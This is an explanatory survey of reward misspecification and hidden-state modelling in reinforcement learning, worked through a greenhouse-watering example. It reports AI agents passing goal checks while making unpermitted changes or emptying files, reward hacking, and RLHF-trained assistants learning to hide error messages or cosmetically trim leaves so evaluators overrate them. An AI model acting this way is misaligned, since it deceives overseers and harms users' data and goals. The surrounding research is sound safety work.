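The greenhouse example now includes the plants' roots. Each time the controller waters moist soil, healthy roots have a 0.1 chance of rotting, and rotted roots never recover. Watering dry soil is safe, and the roots don't affect how fast the soil dries. The grower wants moist soil only because living plants need it. Her real goal gives 1 when the soil is moist and the roots are healthy, and subtracts 0.2 for each watering.

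She can't write this goal as a reward on "moist" and "dry". She wants a reward of 1 for moist soil with healthy roots and 0 for moist soil with rotted roots, but the model has a single state for both. A reward machine wouldn't help, because rot occurs by chance, so two beds can have identical records of moisture and watering even though only one has rotted roots. Rot is likely after a long record of watering moist soil, but only someone who already knows about rot could infer that.

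Suppose the designer keeps the original reward of 1 for moist soil. The best policy in the two-state model still waters at every step, and the model still gives it a value of 8. To find its real value to the grower, start with what happens after the roots rot. The controller keeps watering for nothing, which is worth −0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = −2. While the roots are healthy it earns 0.8 per step, and they survive each watering with probability 0.9. So

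V = 0.8 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × (−2)), hence 0.19 × V = 0.62 and V ≈ 3.26.

Watering only dry soil never causes rot, so its real value is the same as its value in the model.

| Policy | Value in the two-state model | Real value to the grower |
|---|---|---|
| Water at every step | 8.00 | 3.26 |
| Water only dry soil | 6.28 | 6.28 |

Both columns start from moist soil with healthy roots. The model ranks the policies in the wrong order even though its transition probabilities are correct, the Markov property holds, and the controller receives exactly the rewards the model predicts. More data on moisture and reward would not reveal the error, because the model is right about both.

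A controller that could see the roots wouldn't beat 6.28 either. Watering moist soil even once and then returning to the safe policy is worth only 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 6.28, or about 5.88. If the roots start healthy, the best policy depends only on whether the soil is dry or moist. The old states are therefore enough for choosing the best actions, though not for specifying what the grower wants.

The designer may still seem able to express the goal on the old states, because a reward can single out any one policy that doesn't randomise. Here, a small extra penalty of more than about 0.17 for watering moist soil makes watering only dry soil the best policy in the two-state model.

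This produces the right behaviour, but only because someone who knew about roots worked out the answer and wrote it into the table. The new reward does not depend on whether the roots are healthy. If a disease rots them, the model still gives the bed a value of 6.28, while its real value under this policy is about −0.62, the total negative reward from watering dead plants. If the grower switches to a variety whose roots never rot, the extra penalty makes the controller water too seldom, and she gets 6.28 instead of 8. A reward based on root health would stay the same in both cases, and only the transition probabilities would need to change.

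Instead of writing the reward, a designer could try to infer it from what a good gardener does, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. But *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) notes that such methods typically rely on features that somebody has defined in advance. A program that watches a gardener water only dry soil, and records only moisture and watering, could conclude that she dislikes watering moist soil and learn a penalty for it without learning why she avoids it.

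Inconsistent behaviour can hint that the recorded states leave something out. A gardener who stops watering beds with wilted leaves would seem to act differently in the same recorded state. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such inconsistencies to estimate how much relevant information the records might lack. It represents everything missing from each recorded sequence as a single hidden factor. The estimate could give a designer reason not to trust the inferred reward, but it wouldn't identify the roots as the problem. If a careful gardener's plants never rotted, the records wouldn't show this inconsistency at all.

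### How much an incomplete goal can cost

The greenhouse example shows that leaving something out of a goal can lead to large losses. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when the loss has no limit. In their model, the state of the world consists of L numbers, called attributes, and a human always prefers more of each. Because of a constraint, beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. The human gives a robot a proxy goal that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The robot then keeps increasing the proxy as far as the constraint allows.

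Their example is a system that recommends content. The four attributes are advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Their sum is the true utility, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. The proxy is revenue plus engagement, because these are easier to measure.

Suppose no attribute can fall below 0, revenue and engagement start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7.

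| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point for the human | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The robot helps at first, but the proxy gives it no reason to stop at the best point, so the robot continues until the human is worse off than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy mentions.

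Their main theorem, on unlimited losses, requires the true utility, the constraint and the proxy to be continuous and strictly increasing in the attributes they depend on. The main condition is that, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world too much in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Then, for any level u and any incomplete proxy, if an attribute that the proxy leaves out can fall low enough, optimising the proxy completely eventually brings true utility down to u or below. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some level, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot can optimise completely without this guaranteed fall in true utility.

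These conditions limit where the theorem applies. In the recommendation example with a floor of 0, the human ends with 14.1, which is worse than before but not a catastrophe. The grower's loss is also limited, because rotted roots can't get worse. The constraint makes every attribute compete for the same resources, whereas a real system might have no reason to touch some of the things its goal leaves out. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) adds that an inaccurate proxy needn't be harmful. If it equals the true reward plus a constant, every value is wrong but the ranking is right, and optimising it causes no systematic decline. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the behaviour that optimisation selects.

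Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the robot to hold every attribute the proxy leaves out at its starting value, so that a suitable proxy rises only when true utility rises. They admit this is hard to require when the attributes are numerous and unknown. The second is for the human to keep updating the proxy to include whatever currently matters most. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the human to react.

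Both remedies require somebody to keep track of what the proxy omits. That is possible in their model because the state includes all L attributes, and only the robot's goal is incomplete. The grower is in a worse position, because her list of states doesn't include roots.

### Experiments with incomplete goals

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments, trained agents on them, and measured how well the agents did by the true reward. They called the flaw in four of the proxies "ontological", meaning that the proxy and the true reward used different quantities to capture the same concept.

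| Environment | True reward | Proxy | Did true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway traffic | short commutes and gentle acceleration | high average speed replaces short commutes | yes |
| Epidemic policy | health, economic and political costs | leaves out political costs | yes |
| Insulin dosing | expected cost of treatment | medical risk | yes |
| Riverraid, a video game | game score | staying alive while shooting little | no |

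In the traffic simulation, the agent controlled a car that had to merge onto a motorway. Agents with small neural networks slowed the other traffic a little and merged. Those with larger networks stopped the car on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars already on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it also raised the average commute time, because the people in the stopped car never reached their destination.

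Choosing the wrong quantity isn't always harmful. In the video game, larger networks flew the plane better, so it survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which raised the score. Five of the nine proxies lowered the true reward.

These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the networks were small and the tasks narrow. They also support a more limited conclusion than the word "ontological" may suggest, because the researchers could calculate the true reward in every simulation, so the information was available even when the proxy did not use it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) notes that the failure in today's large models is usually that a model learns to look good under evaluation without doing what its developers wanted, and that it rarely looks like a complete collapse of the task.

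More recent work measures how often an agent passes a check on its task while doing something the check doesn't cover. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 language models 201 office tasks and access to email, a calendar and a ticket system. For each task, it specified the result the user wanted and, separately, the changes the agent was allowed to make. In one kind of task, an agent asked to reply to a customer's email might also comment on a linked internal ticket. The goal check still passes because it covers only the reply.

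Among the runs that achieved the goal, 12.8% included a change made without permission. But this figure includes ambiguous requests, for which the right response was to ask a question and the goal check had nothing to test. On the 156 unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%. The benchmark counts even slight breaches of permission, so these aren't rates of serious harm.

*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found much higher rates among coding agents, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5. In one task, the user asked for a script that would append one file to another and could be run more than once without adding the same text again. The agent met this requirement by emptying the source file. The script passed the original test, which checked only the combined file. A second test, which the researchers' system had written to look for this damage, detected it.

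Across 150 such tasks, agents passed the original test 95.1% of the time, but completed only 37.0% of tasks without causing the damage in question. Each case entered the benchmark only after an earlier, weaker agent had caused the damage, so these rates don't reflect everyday use. The agents hadn't been trained on these tests, so the results show what a goal check can miss rather than what happens when an agent optimises for it. Developers also use programs like these as training rewards, and the goal then leaves out whatever the program fails to check.

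### Penalising side effects

Since a designer can't name everything that might go wrong, several researchers have tried to discourage side effects in general. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) compares the difficulty to the old "frame problem" in artificial intelligence, because each action can have many effects and writing a penalty for every bad one is impractical. The paper proposes keeping the incomplete reward and subtracting a penalty for changing what the agent could do later. If this works, the grower doesn't have to mention roots in her reward.

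*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) proposes relative reachability, a method that penalises an action if it makes states harder to reach than if the agent had done nothing. In its simplest form, the reachability of a state is the highest probability of eventually reaching it under any policy. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, multiplied by a weight the designer chooses.

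In the two-state greenhouse, each state can always be reached from the other, so the penalty is zero for every action and the controller still waters at every step.

If the state list includes the roots, there are four states. When the roots rot, the two states with healthy roots become permanently unreachable, so the average loss of reachability across the four states is 0.5. Penalizing this loss can stop the controller from watering moist soil, even if the reward still depends only on moisture. But the penalty's weight must be above about 6.6, because once the roots have rotted there are no healthy roots left to protect, and the controller can water at every step for a value of 8 under its reward function.

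Attainable utility preservation takes a different approach. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) has the designer supply some auxiliary reward functions on the given states and actions. They don't need to describe anything that the designer wants. The penalty measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to earn each one, compared with doing nothing. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) writes it as

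Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀) |

where a₀ is the action of doing nothing and Qᵢ(s, a) is the most auxiliary reward i that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. The method then rescales the penalty so that the size of the auxiliary rewards doesn't matter.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that agents with randomly generated auxiliary rewards avoided side effects "*without* specification of what counts as a side effect". This is probably because large, irreversible changes affect the agent's ability to pursue many different goals, including the one the designer should have written.

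In the two-state greenhouse, however, the penalty discourages watering dry soil, which is safe, more than watering moist soil, which rots the roots. Suppose the auxiliary rewards depend only on the state. Watering dry soil changes the next state from certainly dry to certainly moist, while watering moist soil only removes a 0.5 chance that the next state will be dry. Before rescaling, the penalty for watering dry soil is therefore exactly twice the penalty for watering moist soil, whatever the auxiliary rewards are.

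Including root health in the states makes a useful penalty possible. An auxiliary reward of 1 whenever the roots are healthy is worth 10 to an agent that keeps them healthy forever. Watering moist soil loses this value with probability 0.1, so the penalty is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. Watering dry soil has no penalty. With random auxiliary rewards, the penalty would reflect changes in both moisture and root health.

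Side-effect penalties reduce what the designer has to know. The grower doesn't have to say that rot is bad, or even know that it can happen, but her model must still distinguish healthy roots from rotted ones. It might do so because she installed a root sensor for some other purpose. A state that is a complete game board or a detailed image may include many things that nobody thought to mention. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* lists further difficulties with the original attainable utility method: it requires working out the best policy for every auxiliary reward, provides no principled way to choose the weight of the penalty, and doesn't guarantee how often violations will occur.

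In tests in SafeLife, a more complex game environment, researchers reduced the computation needed by using a single auxiliary reward. *Be Considerate* (2021) explains that they computed this reward with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The agent avoided many side effects, but a penalty based on this reward can respond only to differences that the compression preserves. If the grower used a camera and an autoencoder, the system could still miss the first signs of rot.

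## Partial observability: hidden states that are still listed in advance

The grower can repair her list of states by adding root health. The model then has four states, dry or moist soil with healthy or rotted roots, and she can write her real goal as a reward on them. But the roots are underground, and the controller has only a reliable moisture probe and a camera pointed at the leaves, so it can't be certain which of the four states it is in.

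The standard model for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of observations O and an observation function Ω(o | s′, a), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′. A state can be hidden because several states produce the same observation, because the sensor makes mistakes, or both. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012) gives the example of inspecting machines and bridges, where someone must choose to inspect to learn about their condition, and an inspection may still miss a flaw. The mathematics came from operations research, and *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied it to artificial agents.

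### Beliefs over the list

Since the agent can't see the state, its best action may depend on everything it has done and observed so far. It doesn't have to store all of this. As Doshi-Velez, in *The Infinite Partially Observable Markov Decision Process*, explains, the agent can replace the whole history with a belief b, which gives each listed state a probability b(s). After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

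b′(s′) = Ω(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | b, a)

The sum is the predicted probability of each state after the action. Multiplying by the observation function then raises the probability of states that make o likely. The denominator, Pr(o | b, a), is the total probability of o under the model, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add to 1.

The beliefs form the states of a new decision process. Its reward is the average of the old one, weighted by belief:

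R(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

and its Bellman equation has the same form as before:

V∗(b) = maxₐ [ R(b, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | b, a) V∗(b′) ]

This process is fully observable, because the agent always knows its own belief. It is much harder to solve, because even two hidden states give infinitely many possible beliefs. Exact solutions are practical only for tiny problems. In the terms used earlier, the belief is an agent state, and it can cover only the states the designer listed.

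### Three yellow leaves

Suppose the roots have a 0.1 chance of being rotted when the controller starts. A camera reading shows yellow leaves with probability 0.8 if the roots are rotted and 0.1 if they are healthy. For now, the controller waters only dry soil, so the condition of the roots doesn't change. Given that condition, the readings are independent of each other.

After one yellow reading, the probability of rot is

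0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.08 / 0.17 ≈ 0.47.

Each yellow reading multiplies the odds of rot by 8, so two in a row bring the probability of rot to 88% and three bring it to 98%. If the model is right, the controller should be exactly this confident.

Now suppose the roots are healthy, and the leaves are yellow because the soil is short of iron. None of the four states includes iron. The controller gets three yellow readings, does the same arithmetic and assigns rot a probability of 98%. It can divide probability among the four listed states, but it cannot represent the possibility that the true cause is missing from the list.

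This happens because the denominator in Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the listed states to total 1 after every reading, however badly all of those states predicted it. If the grower digs up a root and shows the controller that it is sound, the controller returns to "healthy" and treats the three yellow readings as a one-in-a-thousand coincidence. It still assigns no probability to a third cause. A person who kept a record of the denominators might notice such coincidences piling up, but that check would come from outside the model. It would also find nothing if nobody dug up a root and the iron shortage happened to turn leaves yellow 80% of the time.

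The designer could add a state called "something else", with a prior probability of 0.01, taken from "healthy", and a 0.5 chance of yellow leaves. Its probability is only 2% after three yellow readings, but rises to 58% after the grower finds a sound root. This is an improvement, because the controller could now ask for help. But the problem of the goal remains, because the designer has to choose a reward for "something else" without knowing whether it is an iron shortage that a cheap treatment would cure or a virus that will kill every plant.

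Some extensions allow uncertainty about the probabilities but keep the list of states fixed. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) studies robust POMDPs, in which the designer gives a set of possible values for a probability instead of an exact figure. Suppose the probability of yellow leaves is between 0.6 and 0.9 if the roots are rotted, and between 0.05 and 0.2 if they are healthy. Three yellow readings then put the probability of rot between 75% and 99.8%. This range makes the controller more cautious about rot, but it still cannot consider iron deficiency, which is not one of its listed states.

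The claim that a belief can replace the history also depends on the list of states. In *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs*, Powell (2020) argues that any properly modelled sequential decision problem is Markovian, but that any model of a real decision problem is possibly non-Markovian. For example, the controller in each of two greenhouses may be 98% sure of rot when one bed has rotted roots and the other lacks iron. New plants will stay green in the first and turn yellow in the second, so the belief leaves out something that affects the future.

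### A goal on states that nobody sees

Under the grower's real goal, waiting when the soil is moist earns 1 if the roots are healthy and 0 if they are rotted, so its expected reward is 0.53 after one yellow reading and 0.02 after three. Uncertainty lowers the expected reward but does not make the goal less definite, and the designer still decides what "rotted" means.

Adding a third action, replacing the plants, shows how the goal and the belief work together. Replacement subtracts 3 from the reward, and the new plants also have a 0.1 chance of rotted roots. A simple controller compares replacing the current plants now with never replacing them, and in both cases waters only dry soil afterwards. Starting from moist soil, this watering policy is worth 6.28 if the roots are healthy and −0.62 if they are rotted, as before.

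| Yellow readings in a row | Probability of rot | Value of keeping the plants | Value of replacing them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5.59 | 2.59 |
| 1 | 47% | 3.03 | 2.59 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.23 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 98% | −0.50 | 2.59 |

The controller replaces the plants after two yellow readings. This is sensible if the cause is rot, but if the soil lacks iron, the new plants also turn yellow and the controller soon replaces them. It could go on doing this indefinitely while following its reward function and updating its belief correctly. The grower might value a plant that needs iron almost as highly as a healthy one, but she had no state to assign that value to.

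A POMDP can also be used to calculate the value of information. After one yellow reading, looking at the roots before deciding would raise the expected value from 3.03 to 4.54, so the look is worth about 1.5 to the controller. A test of the soil's iron would be worth nothing to it, because each result is equally likely in every listed state.

These calculations assume that the designer supplies the reward function. A controller that never sees the roots may be unable to learn such a reward, however much experience it gets.

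Choosing the hidden states is easiest when engineers already understand the system. For a pendulum, they may know that the relevant quantities are the mass and length of the arm, but not their values. In *Bayesian Nonparametric Methods for Partially-Observable Reinforcement Learning*, Doshi-Velez, Pfau and colleagues (2012) contrast this with medicine, where a patient's state could be anything from a set of symptoms to a complete molecular description. They note that many methods for partially observable problems nevertheless assume that the set of states is known in advance.

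### What a capable agent must know about the states

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent is good at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can give it goals and see which actions it picks can reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment. This seems to support the hope that a sufficiently capable agent would come to understand its environment whether or not the designer described it well.

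The goals are sequences of conditions on states and actions, such as "reach moist soil, then wait, then find the soil dry at the next step". An agent may also receive a choice of several sequences, any of which will do. The depth n of a goal is the number of conditions in its longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The theorem then guarantees an estimate of each transition probability P with an error of at most

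√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof estimates transition probabilities from the agent's choices. To find out how often moist soil dries when left alone, we can offer the agent a goal with two alternatives. In the first, it starts by watering, and of the next 20 times it waits on moist soil, at most k are followed by dry soil. In the second, it starts by waiting, and more than k of the 20 are followed by dry soil. No policy can influence what happens after the agent waits on moist soil, so only the first action matters, and it commits the agent to one alternative. An ideal agent picks the more likely one. As k rises from 0, it switches to "at most k" when k reaches 10, which suggests a probability of about 10/20, or 0.5. Longer sequences improve the estimate. For an agent with a failure rate of 10% on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

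The theorem assumes a finite environment with fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. The greenhouse fails this condition if plants can't be replaced, because rotted roots never recover. The theorem also assumes that the agent pursues goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for immediate outcomes only, without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities. The bound doesn't require the agent to know much about very rare transitions.

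Richens and colleagues tested a version of the method on agents in random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents became able to handle longer goals. They caution that the result shows that the policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also limited the proof to fully observed environments, and wrote that it wasn't clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables.

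*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only observations and may randomise, provided δ is below one half. This limit makes sense because an agent that knows nothing achieves at least half of the best success rate by tossing a coin between two alternatives.

The extended theorem holds even if all states produce the same observation. For example, a controller with no probe or camera might be given the bet about drying soil. After its first action, it can water and wait at random. It will eventually have waited on moist soil 20 times, although it can't detect when. It is as likely to win the bet as a controller that observes everything, but it may never detect that it has won. To choose the right side of the bet, it needs information about how often moist soil dries.

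Cifuentes points out that this works because the goals refer to the real states and set no deadline. A penalty for taking a long time might make the theorem false. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent in a world where everything looks the same could be optimal without knowing any transition probability. Cifuentes left it to future work to determine which transitions one could then recover.

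The theorem therefore gives the designer less than it first seems to, because it assumes that the goals are written in terms of the designer's listed states and that the agent already understands those terms and responds to them correctly. A blind controller couldn't learn from its observations how often the soil dries, so it would need another source, perhaps a trainer who can see the soil and reports which goals succeeded. A grower who questions a capable controller about her four states can find out what it knows about moisture and rot, but she won't discover the iron shortage, because none of her questions is about iron.

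### When the evaluator sees only part of the picture

Many developers don't write a reward function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of records of an agent's behaviour, a program fits a reward to their choices, and the agent trains on that reward. The usual theory assumes that these people see the states. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what happens when the agent sees the full state but the human evaluator sees only observations.

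In their model, the human forms a belief about what really happened and tends to prefer the record with the higher expected return under that belief. The return is the discounted sum of rewards. A standard RLHF program doesn't account for this belief. With enough data, it learns how good each course of events looks to the human, and the agent then optimises for looking good.

Suppose the grower judges a bed of moist soil from photographs of its leaves, again with a 0.1 prior chance of rot. She expects a reward of 0.53 if the leaves are yellow and 0.98 if they are green. The controller can cut off yellow leaves, which lowers the reward by 0.2. If she doesn't consider that the controller might do this, she values the trimmed bed at 0.78 even after subtracting the 0.2, so she prefers it to the untrimmed bed with yellow leaves. Trimming does nothing for the roots, so her actual reward is 0.2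 lower than if the controller had left the leaves alone.

Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the human overestimates the return by more on average than under another policy, and the policy scores higher on the learned objective as a result. In the opposite fault, overjustification, the agent reduces the human's underestimation of its work but achieves a lower true return, like a student who spends a whole meeting proving that last week's work was done. They compare a policy that is optimal only under the learned reward with one that is optimal only under the true reward. If the state determines the observation, the first policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the second.

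Their examples concern an assistant that installs software while the human reads only a log. In one, the assistant can hide error messages, and it learns to do so if the human doesn't sufficiently suspect that a silent log conceals a failure. In the other, a successful installation is silent by default, and a human who is too suspicious of silence teaches the assistant to produce long logs that she would rather not read. In simulations, the first assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted, and the second did so with four exceptions. These problems are deliberately tiny. For evidence from language models, Lang and colleagues cite 2024 experiments by Denison and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, in which deceptive behaviour emerged when evaluators had a partial view or too little time.

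A program that knew exactly what the human believes after each observation could correct for some of this, but not always all of it. Suppose two courses of events look the same to her and she considers them equally likely. Adding 5 to the value of one and subtracting 5 from the value of the other changes none of her choices, so no amount of feedback could reveal the difference. In the example with hidden errors, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so her choices are consistent with a reward that strongly favours suppressing them. In the example with long logs, the structure of the problem rules out this ambiguity, and the feedback determines the return up to a constant.

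When Lang and colleagues gave the learning program the correct beliefs, it found the best policy in three of four tests where ordinary RLHF had failed, although they attribute one of the three to luck. They prove that small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return, as long as there is no ambiguity. They also mention combining easily collected judgements from partial views with a few from full views, which are harder to collect.

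All of this assumes that the human has beliefs about the same list of states that the model uses. Lang and colleagues recognise that people don't form beliefs about the whole state of a complex environment, and suggest modelling their expectations about the features that matter for reward instead. That seems more realistic, but someone still has to identify the features. A grower who has never heard of iron shortages hasn't assigned a probability to one, so the program has no belief of hers to correct for.

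### Models that can add states or objects

Doshi-Velez designed the infinite POMDP for cases where nobody knows how many hidden states to list. The model allows infinitely many states, and its prior gives later ones less and less probability. The agent describes in detail only the states it thinks it has visited. A single catch-all state stands for the rest and behaves like the average of the prior. The agent starts with a simple model and adds states as it needs them to explain its observations and rewards. The designer supplies the actions, the possible observations and reward values, the discount factor and the priors.

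In one test, the agent had to walk along a corridor of six positions, where only the two ends looked distinctive. At first it grouped the whole middle section into one state, but it eventually inferred six states from the number of steps needed to reach the goal. In a second test, the corridor had loops with identical upper and lower branches, and the agent never gave the two branches separate states. It learned to perform optimally in both tests.

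On standard problems, it often needed far fewer states than the designers had used. The following table compares its results with those of a similar learning method that was given the true number of states.

| Problem | True number of states | Average number inferred | Reward, number inferred | Reward, number given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 2 | 2.1 | 4.06 | 0.49 |
| Shuttle | 8 | 2.1 | 10 | 10 |
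| Network | 7 | 4.36 | 6508 | 7267 |
| Gridworld | 26 | 7.36 | −13 | −51 |
| Dialog | 51 | 2 | −1009 | −1326 |

In the dialogue problem, an agent with two states did better than one that was told there were 51. Doshi-Velez and colleagues therefore treat a state as whatever information makes the process Markov, and argue that the right representation is the one that lets the agent earn the most reward.

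That is a good standard for acting, but it doesn't help a designer who wants to refer to the missing 49 states. Suppose people work in the upper branches of the looped corridor, and the designer wants the agent to stay out. The agent has one state for both branches, so no reward on its states could express this. It would learn to separate them if the rewards differed, because it treats rewards as a second kind of observation. But then something outside the agent must already detect which branch it is in and change the reward accordingly.

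The infinite POMDP could help the grower in one respect. After the controller has replaced the plants a few times and detected yellowing in the new ones, it has evidence of a condition that new plants don't cure and could add a state for it. The state would have no name, and the grower's reward function, written for healthy and rotted roots, would have no entry for it. The controller would have to estimate the state's reward from the reward signal. If that signal came from a program written to account only for rot, the estimate would reproduce the program's mistake.

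Another line of work starts from objects. *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages* (Arora, Braz and colleagues, 2012) describes open-universe models, in which the number of objects is unknown and it may also be unclear whether two observations are of the same object. *First-Order Open-Universe POMDPs* (Srivastava, Russell and colleagues, 2014) extends a language for such models to decision problems, including cases that earlier systems couldn't represent, such as seeing a new object and picking it up. In *Integrating Human-Provided Information Into Belief State Representation Using Dynamic Factorization* (2018), a robot doesn't know which objects exist and learns about them through its own sensors and from statements in a formal language that stand in for what people might tell it.

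The goal, like the belief, no longer has to depend on a fixed list of objects. With such a list, the grower would have to name each slug she wanted the controller to remove. In a language with a general term for slugs, she can ask for a bed with no slugs in it, which covers slugs nobody has seen yet. The controller can also represent uncertainty about whether this morning's slug is the same one as last night's.

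But the controller is uncertain about how many slugs there are and which is which, while the designer's program supplies the concept of a slug. If the program has terms for plants, slugs and root rot but none for what the soil contains, any new objects will be of those same kinds. The controller would have to explain the yellow leaves by rot, slugs or chance, and it could not become aware of another kind of cause unless the language itself were changed.

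## Replacing environment states with histories

The controller couldn't represent an iron shortage because somebody had left iron off the list of possible causes. A designer can avoid this problem by describing the greenhouse only in terms of the controller's actions and observations. The model can then be correct even if the grower has never heard of iron. But this also removes the states to which the grower was going to assign rewards.

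### An environment without states

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, use a model of this kind, the history process. The designer fixes a finite set of actions A and a finite set of observations O. H is the set of all finite histories, and the environment is a function

e : H × A → Δ(O)

where Δ(O) is the set of probability distributions over observations. Given everything that has happened so far and the next action, e gives the probability of each possible next observation.

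In the greenhouse, an observation might be a probe reading together with a leaf colour. After three observations of yellow leaves and the action of replacing the plants, e gives the probability that the new leaves will be yellow. The definition of e doesn't refer to the cause, which could be rot, iron or something undiscovered. Any MDP or POMDP with finitely many actions and observations defines a history process, because one can calculate these probabilities from its states. The reverse doesn't hold for finite models, since a history process may have infinitely many hidden states and may never return to an earlier situation.

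The agent still uses states. Bowling and Elelimy let it sort histories into a finite number of groups and choose its policy over those groups. They call the groups states, but warn that the groups needn't have the Markov property. In the terms used earlier, these groups are agent states.

### Why some researchers want to drop the MDP

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment but none of an agent. The paper traces this partly to the MDP, which assumes that the environment defines the states. It also objects to treating learning as a search for a solution. Every finite MDP has a fixed optimal policy, so it seems natural for an agent to find that policy and stop learning.

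Bowling and Elelimy add that the MDP supports, and depends on, three other habits: looking for optimal policies, judging agents by expected total reward, and testing them in environments that restart. They don't think POMDPs solve the problem, because POMDPs usually come with the same assumptions about the environment. They appeal to the "big world hypothesis" that the world is far more complex than an agent inside it can represent. Even a world with fixed laws would then seem to the agent to change unpredictably. A real agent also can't go back and try again, just as a reader can't return to the state they were in before reading a sentence.

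They would instead judge an agent by the situations it actually reached, asking whether some systematic change to its policies would have done better there. They concede that this test doesn't rank agents clearly, because different agents reach different situations.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, apply the argument to systems already in use. They claim that if a system can't be optimal but still receives a reward after its release, it should keep learning. Its environment may change, whether through its own actions or for outside reasons, its owners may change the goal, and it may meet events that never came up in training. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a code completion system that handles over 400 million requests a day. It learns from users' responses in cycles of 1.5 to 2 hours, which reduced the number of suggestions by 21% and raised the acceptance rate by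 28%. Another is the ride service Lyft, where a matching system that learned while in use brought in over $30 million a year in additional revenue. They accept that a fixed policy is enough for checkers, which a program has solved.

These are good reasons not to rely on a fixed list of states when choosing actions. They help less with choosing goals, because such systems learn from something a company can easily record, such as whether a user accepts a suggestion. A user may accept a suggestion that contains a subtle bug.

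### AIXI

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter devised, takes the approach to an extreme. Its hypotheses are all the programs that could produce observations in response to actions. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives a compact definition. A program q that is |q| bits long has a weight of 2 to the power −|q|, so shorter programs count for more. The probability of a history h is the total weight of the programs that reproduce its observations:

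ξ(h) = Σ 2^(−|q|), summed over every q that reproduces h.

AIXI uses these probabilities to predict what would follow each action, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

Suppose only two programs fit the controller's record so far. One is 20 bits long and predicts green leaves next, while the other is 23 bits long and predicts yellow. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so AIXI gives green leaves a probability of 8/9. If the leaves turn out yellow, AIXI discards the shorter program. In a real case, infinitely many programs would fit any record.

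Some of these programs produce the same observations as an iron shortage would. AIXI could therefore learn that new plants will also turn yellow, although nobody listed the cause. It assumes that the environment is computable. AIXI itself cannot be computed, so it serves as a theoretical standard rather than a design.

None of AIXI's programs has to contain a variable labelled "roots", so the grower can't rely on one to specify her goal. AIXI doesn't need one because each observation includes a numerical reward, and its goal is to maximise the sum of those rewards.

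### Predictions in place of hidden states

A practical agent needs a much shorter summary of its history. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) proposes a summary made of predictions. It defines a test as a sequence of actions and observations, such as "replace the plants, see green leaves, wait, see yellow leaves". The prediction for a test is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation (PSR) is a list of predictions for a few tests, chosen so that they determine the prediction for every other test.

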